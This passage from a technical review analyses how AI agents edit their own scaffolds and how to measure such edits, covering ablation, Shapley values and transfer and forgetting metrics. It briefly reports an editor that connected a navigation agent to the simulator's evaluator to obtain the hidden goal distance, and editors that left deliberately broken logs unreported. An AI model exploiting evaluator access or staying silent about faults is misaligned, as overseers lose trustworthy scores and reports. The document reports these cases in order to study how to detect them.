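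Comparing single attempts is a better way to judge the scaffold itself. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.9% of the tasks with the initial scaffold and 73.0% with the evolved one, and GPT-5.4 went from 75.9% to 78.6%. These gains are modest, and they were measured on the same tasks that guided the edits. Within five attempts, sequential refinement solved 90.4% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and 93.3% with GPT-5.4, compared with 83.2% and 89.3% for evolution. When test results are available for a task, using them to fix the solution seems to work better than using them to fix the scaffold.

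These results don't show whether the scaffold would help on other tasks. Parallel sampling can't carry gains over to other tasks because it keeps no changes. To test whether the scaffold could, Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the editor to learn from, 10 for choosing among the scaffolds, and 34 held-out tasks. On the held-out tasks, the evolved scaffold averaged 63.2%, the same as the initial one. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points and GPT-5.4 gained nothing.

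The edits were mostly sensible. Under harness evolution, the editor told the solver to produce its output early and to copy fragile files before changing them. When such advice stopped helping, the editor wrote code to enforce it. Under harness scaling, the editor mainly recorded facts about particular tasks, such as which version of the Coq proof assistant a certain compiler needs. Wang and colleagues point out that a competent agent can often rediscover such facts within one attempt, so storing them saves time but rarely turns a failure into a success. The longer instructions may also hinder the solver.

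A rerun of the experiment used ten attempts instead of five and only Claude Opus 4.6. The evolved scaffold's pass@1 with tests rose only from 73.0% to 73.6%, and its held-out score was 63.0%, slightly below the initial scaffold's 63.3%. With tests, harness scaling solved 94.4% of tasks within ten attempts, just ahead of sequential refinement at 93.1%.

### Games in which editing the scaffold helps

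Wang and colleagues suspected that scaffold edits would be more useful on unfamiliar tasks, so they turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out even what counts as winning. To score an agent on a level, the number of actions a human needed is divided by the number the agent needed, and the result is squared. The score is capped slightly above human performance. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a human gets a quarter of the points.

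On the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could edit the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The number of levels completed shows more clearly where the improvement came from. The games have 7.3 levels on average. VISTA is an existing scaffold for playing them, with tools for inspecting images.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
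|---|---|---|
| General coding agent, fixed | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| VISTA, fixed | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| VISTA, agent edits its memory | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| VISTA, agent edits memory, skills, tools and hooks | 6.2 | 4.8 |

For Claude Opus 4.8, most of the improvement came from the agent's own edits. For GPT-5.6 Terra, switching from a general coding agent to the fixed version of VISTA added 2.4 levels, and all later edits added 1.3. Letting Terra edit tools as well as memory made little difference on average, with Terra completing more levels in nine games and fewer in seven.

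In one of those nine, tr87, the player has to match small symbols. With memory edits alone, Terra misread the symbols, filled its notes with failed combinations, and had cleared one of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one that extracted the exact pixels and another that compared symbols under rotation and reflection. It then cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

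The second set of games comes from EdgeBench, where the agent spends 12 hours writing and improving a program that plays a game such as NetHack or runs a simulated transport company. Five games and two models gave ten comparisons between harness scaling, which edits the scaffold, and sequential refinement. Harness scaling scored 2.7 to 17.0 points higher in seven comparisons and at most 2.0 points lower in the other three. Its average gain was 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.8 for GPT-5.4.

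The 12-hour experiment is the stricter of the two because its time limit included editing, during which the agent could not work on the game. In the transport game, GPT-5.4 with scaffold editing had 20.6 points after two hours, against 49.5 without it, and never quite caught up. ARC-AGI-3 limits agents to 2,000 game actions but does not limit computation. An agent that writes a search program can try thousands of moves on its own copy of the puzzle, and only the moves it plays in the real game count toward the limit. Some of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore reflect extra computation.

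In both sets of games, the agent improves its scaffold for one long task. A tool written on the first level of an ARC-AGI-3 game can help on the fifth, but each game starts from the same initial scaffold, so nothing learned in one game is available in the next. Some of the edits don't look reusable even within a game. Nine of the tools that Terra wrote for tr87 are named after a single level, such as level3_parse. Its note that symbols can match after rotation or reflection might be more useful elsewhere. To test whether tools and notes help in new games, researchers could give an agent those from 24 games and compare it on the last game with one that starts from the initial scaffold.

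### How far the negative result reaches

Each Terminal-Bench figure is an average of two runs. Without tests, three models each attempted 89 tasks twice, for a total of 534 attempts per method. If these attempts were independent and succeeded about 70% of the time, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. Under that assumption, parallel sampling's 4.9-point lead over evolution is suggestive but not conclusive. The real error from rerunning a fixed scaffold is probably smaller than this estimate. Evolution trails the initial scaffold by 0.8 points, which is well within the noise.

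Rerunning a finished scaffold, though, captures only part of the variation in evolution's results, because a second search would produce different edits. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that adding self-improving memory to web agents increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases, and by more than half in 11 of them, because early successes and failures determine what goes into memory. Two searches per model are therefore weak evidence of how well evolution works on average.

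The held-out test is weaker still. With 34 tasks and two runs, one extra success raises a single model's score by 1.5 points. Across three models, the coin-flip calculation gives a 95% interval of about ±9 points around the observed difference of zero. Even if the true interval is half as wide, the test could have missed a real gain of 4 points. Luo and colleagues' gain of 9.3 points on held-out Terminal-Bench 2 tasks doesn't necessarily contradict this result, because their solver was a weaker model and a stronger one wrote its edits.

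Wang and colleagues also tested only one evolution system, AHE, and they disabled the component that normally searches online for scaffolds people have already tuned for the benchmark. That was right for attribution, since a scaffold found online is not something the agent learned from its own attempts, but it means the results don't measure how well the full system performs. The editor saw only one attempt per task under each scaffold, so it could easily mistake bad luck for a flaw in the scaffold.

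*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two systems that search for scaffolds, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, with a model that wrote up to 50 scaffolds independently and kept the best. GPT-4.1 nano used the scaffolds to answer competition maths questions. On the test questions, the scaffolds from all three searches did worse than a simple majority vote. On repeated testing, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat the independently written one in 49% of comparisons, so building on earlier versions had no visible benefit. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising independent scaffolds before choosing one, the winner did about as well as a ten-way vote.

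*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) reports a similar result on four sets of questions. An editor given all its earlier designs produced agents that averaged 52.2% on held-out questions, while an editor given none averaged 55.9%. A fair test of evolution should therefore compare it with an equal number of independent attempts at writing the scaffold, as well as an equal number of attempts at the tasks.

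*HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its system rejects any edit that mentions a particular task, and it edits tools and instructions separately before merging them. With GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 rose from 54% to 66% in five rounds, more than AHE achieved. Each round runs the search tasks under three scaffolds, so the search used at least 15 attempts per task, and an unchanged agent with 15 checked attempts would be hard to beat on those tasks. But the paper also reports gains on held-out tasks with one attempt each, including a rise from 70.2% to 73.6% with a second model, and repeated sampling can't explain those gains. So AHE's failure to generalise in one experiment doesn't show that scaffold evolution in general fails to generalise.

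The benchmark may also have left little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve, and that the remaining failures come from the model's reasoning. This is only partly convincing, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 84.8% in five, so there were about 15% that it could solve but not reliably. A better scaffold could in principle make the agent solve those on the first attempt, and evolution gained 3.1 of those 15 points.

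### When a reusable change pays for itself

Comparing methods at equal search budgets on a fixed set of tasks puts a reusable scaffold at a disadvantage, because the comparison leaves out the repeated sampling that every new task would require. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) makes the general distinction between the fixed cost of optimising an agent and the variable cost of each run.

Measure all costs in attempts with the original scaffold. Let the search cost *F*, repeated sampling cost *k* per task, and the evolved scaffold cost *r* per task. If sampling and the evolved scaffold solve the same share of new tasks, the evolved scaffold becomes cheaper after

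$$N^* = \frac{F}{k - r}$$

tasks.

The held-out experiment on Terminal-Bench gives a realistic value for *F*. Five rounds on 45 training tasks take 225 attempts, and trying five scaffolds on 10 validation tasks takes another 50, for a total of 275. This total excludes writing the edits, which Wang and colleagues also ignored because it added little compared with the attempts. In their experiment without tests, five parallel attempts raised the average score by 4.1 points. If an evolved scaffold had achieved the same gain on new tasks in a single attempt, it would have saved four attempts per task and made up for the attempts used in the search after 275/4, or about 69 tasks.

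| Evolved scaffold does as well on new tasks as | Cost per task (*r*) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Five attempts with the original | 1 | 69 tasks |
| Five attempts with the original | 1.6 | 81 tasks |
| Two attempts with the original | 1 | 275 tasks |
| Two attempts with the original | 1.6 | 688 tasks |
| Two attempts with the original | 2 or more | Never |
| One attempt with the original | 1 | Never |

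The value of 1.6 corresponds to the 60% increase in tokens that HarnessX needed on household tasks. The last row matches what Wang and colleagues found on held-out tasks, where the evolved scaffold did no better than the original. For a company that handles thousands of similar tasks a day, 275 attempts is negligible, and even a small real gain would be worth having. The count may restart whenever the company changes its model because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the best scaffold depends on the model.

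Many developers wouldn't pay for repeated sampling in the first place. They can compare the cost per solved task instead. If the old agent solves a share *p*₀ of tasks at cost *c*₀ each, and the new one solves *p*₁ at cost *c*₁, the two are equally economical after

$$n^* = \frac{F}{c_0\,p_1/p_0 - c_1}$$

tasks. With a rise from 60% to 66%, a 5% higher cost per task and the same search cost of 275 attempts, break-even comes at 5,500 tasks. If the cost per task rises by 10% or more, it never comes, because the agent's costs have grown at least as fast as its successes.

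El and colleagues made this kind of comparison for automatically designed agents. On two of their four datasets, the designs paid for themselves after about 15,000 questions. On the other two they never did, because the new agents cost more to run and their accuracy gains were too small to justify the expense. This measure gives every solved task equal value, so it can undervalue an agent that solves a few important tasks nothing else could.

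Some reusable material recovers its cost much sooner. In *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025), an expensive model produces demonstrations that a cheaper model then consults. On ALFWorld, 500 demonstrations cost $29.50, and each later task cost 3.5 cents less than running the expensive model, so the demonstrations paid for themselves after 843 tasks. On AppWorld, they did so after 207. These savings combine the effect of the stored demonstrations with that of switching to a cheaper model.

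## Adding and removing changes one at a time

By the end of a search, the kept scaffold usually differs from the original in several places. A gain on held-out tasks shows that the edits help together, but some may do nothing, and others may do harm that the good ones outweigh. Developers who want to prune the scaffold, or copy a useful edit into another agent, have to test the edits separately. The usual methods can give very different estimates of the same edit's effect.

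### Four ways to divide a gain

Suppose a search kept a set *N* of *n* changes. For any subset *S* of *N*, let *v*(*S*) be the expected score of the original scaffold with only the changes in *S* installed. The model, tasks and budget stay the same throughout. Then *v*(∅) is the original agent's expected score, and *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅) is the total gain.

An *add-one ablation* installs a single change in the original scaffold. The effect of change *i* is

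$$v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing).$$

A *leave-one-out ablation* removes a single change from the final scaffold, which gives

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

*Replay* rebuilds the scaffold in the order in which the search kept the changes, and measures how much each one adds to those before it:

$$v(\{1,\dots,i\}) - v(\{1,\dots,i-1\}).$$

When changes are added one at a time, each on top of the last, their measured effects always add up to the whole gain. Developers often still have the intermediate versions, but they need to run them again, because the search favors versions whose recorded scores were raised by luck.

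The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here it is a change's average contribution over every order in which the developers could have added the changes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the changes in *S* come before change *i*. Like the effects from replay, Shapley values add up to the total gain.

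| Method | What it measures | Versions to run for *n* changes | For 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | Whether the change helps the original agent by itself | *n* + 1 | 11 |
| Leave-one-out | Whether the final agent still needs the change | *n* + 1 | 11 |
| Replay | What the change added at the point when the search kept it | *n* + 1 | 11 |
| Shapley value | The change's average contribution over all orders | 2ⁿ | 1,024 |

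Each version also needs many attempts. At 620 per version, as in the earlier paired test, an add-one ablation of ten changes takes about 6,800 attempts and exact Shapley values take about 635,000. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes fewer attempts than computing exact Shapley values. Fifty random orders of ten changes need at most 452 versions, since all the orders share the original and final scaffolds.

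### A worked example

Imagine an agent that repairs software, whose search kept three changes. Change A is a tool that runs the project's tests. B is an instruction to keep revising until the tool reports no failures. C is a reminder to check the syntax of every edited file. The scores are invented:

| Installed | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
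| Score (%) | 40 | 46 | 40 | 41 | 52 | 46 | 41 | 52 |

The whole gain is 12 points, from 40 to 52. The add-one effects of A, B and C are their scores alone minus 40, which gives 6, 0 and 1. The leave-one-out effects are 11, 6 and 0, because the score drops from 52 to 41 without A and to 46 without B, but stays at 52 without C.

The Shapley values require all six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
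|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 8.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

If the search kept A, then B, then C, replay gives the effects in the first row. If it had kept them in a different order, replay could have given B no credit.

| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
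| Add-one | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| Replay (A, B, C) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 8.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 12 |

The main reason for the disagreement is that A and B interact. An instruction to keep going until the tool reports no failures is useless without the tool. Together A and B are worth 12 points, while separately they are worth 6 and 0, so 6 points depend on having both:

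$$v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing) = 52 - 46 - 40 + 40 = 6.$$

An add-one ablation never installs A and B together, so it misses those 6 points. A leave-one-out ablation counts them twice, because removing either change loses all 6. The Shapley value gives 3 to each. A and C also overlap slightly. Running the tests already catches the syntax errors that the reminder would have prevented, so C's one point disappears once A is installed.

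Leave-one-out effects are the right ones for pruning the final scaffold. Removing C would not lower the score, but a team that removed B because its add-one effect is 0 would lose 6 points. Add-one effects are more useful for copying a single edit into an agent that resembles the original. Shapley values divide credit among the edits and can help rank many of them. B's Shapley value of 3 doesn't predict the result of any single experiment in this example, since adding or removing B always changes the score by 0 or 6.

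### Edits to navigation agents

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, used add-one ablation on embodied agents, which perceive and act in a real or simulated space. (They are not the Zhou and colleagues who surveyed coding agents.) They started from four published agents. MapGPT and SmartWay follow written directions through simulated buildings, ExploreEQA explores a simulated home to answer a question about it, and VoxPoser plans a robot arm's movements.

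Three search procedures each edited the same four agents, for a total of twelve searches. ADAS keeps editing the latest version. AFlow picks a parent from an archive, favouring versions with high scores. KDLoop, which Zhou and colleagues designed, records which hypotheses its experiments have confirmed or refuted and which kinds of edit it has tried. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the edits in every search. The solver was GPT-5 mini, except in part of VoxPoser, which used GPT-4o.

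After the searches, the team ran the original and chosen versions three times on held-out tasks: 216 for MapGPT and 100 each for ExploreEQA and SmartWay. The routes were new, though some of the buildings may have appeared in the search. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Agent | Search | Original | Evolved | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapGPT | ADAS | 39.4 | 44.4 | +5.1 | 0.9 to 9.3 |
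| MapGPT | AFlow | 39.4 | 46.0 | +6.6 | 1.9 to 11.4 |
| MapGPT | KDLoop | 39.4 | 44.9 | +5.6 | 1.1 to 10.0 |
| ExploreEQA | AFlow | 44.3 | 48.3 | +4.0 | −3.3 to 11.3 |
| ExploreEQA | KDLoop | 44.3 | 47.7 | +3.3 | −3.0 to 9.7 |
| SmartWay | ADAS | 27.7 | 18.7 | −9.0 | −15.0 to −3.0 |
| SmartWay | KDLoop | 27.7 | 28.0 | +0.3 | −5.3 to 6.0 |

The other five searches have no held-out result. ADAS found nothing better than the original ExploreEQA, the team excluded AFlow's version of SmartWay for a reason explained below, and VoxPoser's tasks are so alike that a held-out set would have meant little.

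On the search tasks, KDLoop raised MapGPT's score from 46.9% to 54.0%, and most of that 7.1-point gain carried over. ExploreEQA's score rose from 43.0% to 47.7% with AFlow and to 46.0% with KDLoop. ExploreEQA's gains were about as large on new questions, but 100 questions are too few to rule out no effect.

The next step was to add single edits to the original agents and run them on the same held-out tasks, again three times:

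| Scaffold and its whole gain | Effect of each edit by itself |
|---|---|
| MapGPT, KDLoop (+5.6) | Action concept +5.7, stop gate +0.3 |
| MapGPT, AFlow (+6.6) | Elevation deadband +5.2, decision rules −0.2, history tags −3.6 |
| ExploreEQA, KDLoop (+3.3) | Answer prior +2.0, sentinel prompt +1.7, sentinel filter +0.7, letter-max −0.6 |
| SmartWay, ADAS (−9.0) | Three-sample vote −7.0, arrival critic +1.0 |

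The action-concept edit accounts for the entire gain in KDLoop's version of MapGPT. It makes the agent tolerate small, noisy elevation differences in its observations, and also rewords the descriptions of headings. AFlow's deadband handles the same noise differently, by treating elevation differences within a set range as zero. Both changes gained more than 5 points on held-out tasks, which is fairly convincing evidence that the handling of elevation was the cause.

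The same model wrote the edits in both searches, so the fact that both found the idea is weaker evidence than it looks. When the team repeated three of the searches in separate sessions, the lists of edits overlapped by more than 75%.

AFlow's version is harder to explain because its three edits gained 6.6 points together, but their gains when tested separately add up to only 1.4. Maybe the history tags harm the original agent but help once the deadband is in place, much as B needed A in the worked example. The 5.2-point discrepancy could also be noise, since its standard error is about 2.8 points, judging by the spread between the three runs. Removing the tags from the final scaffold would test more directly whether they help there, but the study includes only add-one tests.

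ADAS's version of SmartWay gained 4.0 points on the search tasks but lost 9.0 on the held-out ones. Most of the loss came from an edit that takes a vote among three samples from the model. Voting often helps on maths questions, which may be why it looked like a safe addition.

Noise in SmartWay's scores is enough to explain the search gain. In three runs on the same 100 tasks, AFlow's version scored 43%, 32% and 41%, and KDLoop's scored 32%, 35% and 26%. The standard deviation between runs is about 5 points, so the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 4 points, which is as large as the gain.

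Zhou and colleagues then tried three of the edits on real robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a wheeled Hello Robot Stretch 3, in a laboratory and a dining area. MapGPT succeeded in 18 of 48 trials originally and 24 with the action-concept edit. ExploreEQA succeeded in 20 trials originally, 19 with the answer prior, and 20 with the sentinel prompt. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for MapGPT's 12.5-point gain would run from about −7 to +32 points. The gain is encouraging because it agrees with the simulations, but the robot trials alone would be weak evidence for it.

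### Removing parts of a working patch

*Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes parts from the complete scaffold. The paper first trains a 9-billion-parameter model to write patches for the scaffold of a fixed solver, Qwen3.5-9B. This editor model reads a batch of failed attempts and writes a patch. Its training reward is the change in the solver's results on that batch.

A patch can act at four points in the solver's work. It can add guidance at the start of a task or before a decision. After the solver proposes an action, the patch can block it and, in some environments, replace it. After the environment responds, the patch can add instructions for recovering from a failure.

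For the ablation, the patches stayed fixed while the team disabled one position at a time and ran each configuration three times. The benchmarks were WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks) and DBBench (database queries):

| Configuration | WebShop | ALFWorld | DBBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full patch | 41.6 | 52.1 | 65.4 | 53.1 |
| Without start-of-task guidance | 41.5 | 51.3 | 63.8 | 52.2 |
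| Without guidance before decisions | 41.5 | 50.4 | 65.6 | 52.5 |
| Without checks on actions | 31.5 | 50.7 | 65.4 | 49.2 |
| Without recovery after feedback | 41.7 | 41.9 | 65.8 | 49.8 |
| No patch | 31.8 | 40.7 | 60.1 | 44.2 |

The separate benchmarks show that the effects of the four changes don't simply add up, although they nearly do in the averages. The four removals lower the average score by 0.9, 0.6, 3.9 and 3.3 points, or 8.7 in total, and the full patch raises it by 8.9.

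On WebShop, the patches contain only checks on actions. Disabling the other three positions therefore changes nothing, and the resulting scores of 41.5, 41.5 and 41.7 show that the noise is tiny. Disabling the checks removes the whole gain.

DBBench shows a different pattern. The full patch raises the score by 5.3 points, but no single removal lowers it by more than 1.6, and two removals raise it slightly. This is probably because changes at several positions have overlapping effects. A warning about a malformed query, for example, might help equally well before the solver's decision or after the database returns an error. The leave-one-out results alone could therefore give the false impression that the patch hardly mattered.

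On ALFWorld, the losses from the individual removals add up to 14.1 points, more than the whole gain of 11.4, which suggests that some positions depend on each other. This overcount and the undercount on DBBench roughly cancel in the average. Shao and colleagues warn against combining these effects into a general ranking of positions, because each effect depends on the rest of the patch. The averages would also make checks on actions and recovery after feedback look similarly important on every benchmark, although each has a large effect on only one.

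### How deletion can mislead

Deleting one part of a scaffold can change how the remaining parts work. In the HarnessX example, the editor added the WikiTextFetch tool along with an instruction to try it first. If someone deleted the tool but left the instruction, the solver would waste steps calling a missing tool, and the score could fall below its level before the edit. Measuring the tool's contribution by that drop would overstate it, because the leftover instruction would cause part of the drop.

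*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for teams of agents that exchange text messages. A common way to value one agent's message is to delete it and see how much the final score drops. But the next agent then reads an input it would rarely or never get in a normal run.

Let *P* be the distribution of what the next agent normally reads, *P′* the distribution after the deletion, and *V*(*o*) the expected final reward when it reads *o*. The deletion shifts the estimated value by the difference between the average of *V* under *P* and under *P′*, and the size of this bias is at most

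$$(\max V - \min V) \times \mathrm{TV}(P, P').$$

TV, the total variation distance from the first section, ranges from 0 to 1. If the first agent never writes an empty message and the next one reads its messages word for word, the distance is 1, and the bound allows a bias as large as the full range of *V*. Extra runs reduce the random error in the estimate but not the bias.

The bias matters when a researcher wants to compare a message with others the agent might have written. For this, the paper recommends substitution. The researcher restores the run to the point just before the message, inserts an alternative from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish. In a two-agent maths workflow, rankings based on four continuations per message correlated at 0.69 with an independent reference based on 16. A model trained to predict the messages' values reached only 0.29.

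Substitution works only if the researcher can restore everything that affects the rest of the run, including memory and tool results. It also can't detect very small effects. In a ten-agent chain, the first message made very little difference to the final answer, so rankings for that message from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.01, compared with 0.64 in the two-agent chain. Small edits in a large scaffold may be just as hard to rank.

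The theorem concerns messages, but a note or instruction in a scaffold raises the same issue. Deleting the note is a good test of whether the agent does better with it, but if the score falls, the note's content may not be the reason. Replacing the note with neutral text of the same length, or with the version it superseded, helps to separate the effect of its content from the effect of having any note there.

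Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoleFlow*, ran both kinds of test. In their system, one model works through a task by playing a chain of roles, such as planner and validator, and the system can create new specialist roles when an answer fails a check. Removing the ability to create roles lowered the score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, from 55.6 to 45.3. When the researchers kept the new roles but gave them generic descriptions, roughly half to three-quarters of the benefit remained. Much of the improvement therefore came from having another step in the chain, and the rest came from the specialist instructions.

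### Assigning credit during the search

Ablations run after a search cannot guide it. RoleFlow instead measures the effect of each edit while training the model that proposes the edits. Whenever that model suggests adding, removing, swapping or reordering roles, the system runs the chain twice from the same state, once with the edit and once without. The difference in reward is the edit's credit, and during training the edit stays only if the difference exceeds a small threshold. This method is similar to replay, but with a new control run at every step.

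The usual alternative gives every edit in a run the same credit, based on the final result. On three sets of questions, the step-by-step comparison led to scores 2.1 to 2.6 points higher, but used 13.5 chain runs per training question instead of 9.1. The lead is within the variation between training runs (55.6 ± 2.2 versus 53.5 ± 3.9 on HotpotQA), and scores on programming tasks did not improve.

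Scores fell when the system could make several edits before each comparison, to 48.4 on HotpotQA with up to two edits and 50.2 with up to four. One plausible reason is that a shared comparison can't separate a good edit from a bad one made at the same time. But Ge and colleagues tested these versions with one edit at a time, and this mismatch with training may also have lowered the scores.

RoleFlow's edits last for only one task, and during testing it doesn't load the roles it saved in training, so the edits aren't retained changes. The same comparison would work for an edit that the agent keeps.

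*CausalEvo* (Zhang, 2026) applies a similar idea to retained rules. The agent does medical calculations with the help of four short written rules. In each round, the model proposes two more, and the system keeps four of the six. To choose them, it compares sets of four that differ in only one rule, using the same case for both sets. Since the sets have the same number of rules, neither can score higher just by having more, although one may still be longer.

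The system makes six of these comparisons per round, and every rule takes part in two. It then finds the six rule values that best fit the measured differences and keeps the four rules with the highest values. Each round takes 12 runs of the agent. The values describe each rule's average effect, so the system can still drop a rule that helps only in combination with another.

To check whether the values carry any information, Zhang ran the same procedure but shuffled the six values among the rules before choosing. The shuffled version proposes rules, makes comparisons and uses attempts in the same way, so if it did just as well, the real values would be adding nothing. Developers could use this control with any method that scores edits, including the Shapley value.

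On 24 test cases, the agent with real credit values got 17 right. The agent with shuffled values got 15, and so did an agent with no rules. The gain over shuffling is only two cases, or 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to 25.0. If the two agents' outcomes differed on a fifth of cases, detecting a true gain of this size with 80% probability would take about 220 cases. Each version was also trained only once, and Zhang had already used these test cases while developing the method.

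A second measure, accuracy averaged over the ends of six training phases, was 73.3% with real credit values, 68.7% with shuffled ones and 61.9% without rules. If these differences are real, the agent got more than half of the improvement over having no rules even with shuffled values. On a separate set of 120 cases, the full method scored 60.0% and the agent without rules 51.7%, but the interval for the difference again includes zero. The credit values may work, but this experiment is too small to show it.

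### Checking that a change caused the gain

Before crediting a gain to a change, developers should check that the changed code ran, that it used only information available in deployment, and that the gain disappears when they remove the change.

Logs of individual attempts can show whether a patch's code ran and what it did. In one WebShop task, the solver had to buy a black-brown hairpiece for less than $40. Without a patch, it found a suitable product but bought it without choosing a colour, and earned two-thirds of the reward. In the log of the patched attempt, the solver proposed the same purchase, the patch blocked it, and the solver then selected black brown and earned the full reward. Across the batch of ten tasks, complete successes rose from two to five. Shao and colleagues also examined a patch from a larger model that gave a plausible-sounding diagnosis, but the patch's code lowered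 the success rate when it ran.

The second check would have caught the excluded version of SmartWay. That version gave AFlow its best score on the search tasks, 38.7%, which was 9.0 points above the original. But the editor had connected the agent to the simulator's evaluator, which has access to the true distance to the goal. A robot in a real building has no such signal, so Zhou and colleagues did not count the gain.

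An ablation can't expose this kind of leak, because adding the connection would raise the score and removing it would lower it, just as with a legitimate improvement. Testing on new routes wouldn't expose it either, because the evaluator has access to the distance to the goal on those too. Developers have to trace where each edit gets its inputs, or run the evaluator where the agent can't reach it.

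They also can't assume that the editor has checked the logs. In all the VoxPoser searches, Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke part of the logging, so that records of some calls to the language model were missing but scoring still worked. ADAS and AFlow never reported the missing records, and still raised the score by more than 3 points. KDLoop reported them late in the search. One VoxPoser search per procedure is weak evidence of which is generally more careful, but these results show that an editor with full access to the logs can miss a fault in them.

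The final check is to remove a change and see whether the gain disappears. Overlapping edits that might do the same job have to be removed together, because on DBBench, removing any single part of the patch left most of the gain. It also helps to restore the change and see whether the gain returns, since a server problem or an unlucky run can look like the effect of a removal. MapGPT's elevation edits have passed the add-one test on held-out tasks, but nobody has yet reported how the evolved scaffolds perform without them.

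## Carry-over to new tasks and loss of earlier abilities

An ablation on one set of tasks can't show how an edit will affect the tasks an agent encounters later. On Terminal-Bench, for example, evolving the scaffold raised scores by about three points on the tasks that guided the edits but did not raise them on held-out tasks. A retained change can also make the agent worse at something it used to do well.

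To test carry-over, developers give each later agent only the artifacts retained from earlier agents, not their conversation history or temporary files. They score every version on the training tasks, on held-out tasks of similar difficulty, and on harder held-out tasks.

### Measuring transfer and forgetting

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined the usual measures for neural networks that learn one task after another. The same measures work for scaffolds. Let *R*ᵢ,ⱼ be the score on held-out tasks from family *j* after the agent has learned from families 1 to *i*, and let *R*₀,ⱼ be the score of the initial scaffold. In this invented example, an agent learns from code repositories A, B and C in turn:

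| Scaffold | Score on A (%) | Score on B (%) | Score on C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| After learning from A | 60 | 36 | 48 |
| After learning from A and B | 66 | 50 | 54 |
| After learning from A, B and C | 52 | 47 | 62 |

*Backward transfer* is the average change in the score on a family between the point when the agent has just learned from it and the end of the run. With *T* families,

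$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\big) = \frac{(52-60)+(47-50)}{2} = -5.5.$$

A large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting. The loss here would not show in the average over all three repositories, which rises from 40% to 53.7%.

*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier learning on a family the agent has not yet learned from:

$$\mathrm{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\big(R_{i-1,i} - R_{0,i}\big) = \frac{(36-30)+(54-50)}{2} = 5.$$

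Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use an untrained network as their baseline, which does little better than guessing. An agent's initial scaffold already contains a capable model, so subtracting the scaffold's score matters much more. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) points out that, without some way to separate learning from prior ability, a stronger model that learns nothing may do better than a weaker one that learns.

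Some papers, such as *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (2020), report *forgetting* as well as backward transfer. A common definition starts from the best earlier score on each family:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{1 \le i<T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}\Big) = \frac{(66-52)+(50-47)}{2} = 8.5.$$

This is more than 5.5 because learning from B had raised the score on A to 66%, and the agent later lost that improvement too. The winner's curse affects that best earlier score, so this measure tends to overstate forgetting.

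"Forward transfer" also has other definitions. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares the score after learning from a family with that of a model trained on that family alone. If learning only from B gave 48% and learning only from C gave 60%, forward transfer in the example would be 2 points. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, measure how much learning from a family improves the score on that same family, which is 11 points in the example. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition is the closest to the carried-forward gain, since it compares the initial and later scaffolds on tasks that have not yet influenced the agent.

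These measures are easier to interpret if the developers know what the tasks have in common. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL uses controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks. The sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* have a hidden structure that an agent can discover and use later. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), an agent practises two basic tasks before attempting a harder one that combines them. In the control condition, an agent attempts the harder task without this practice.

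### Twenty rounds of chess

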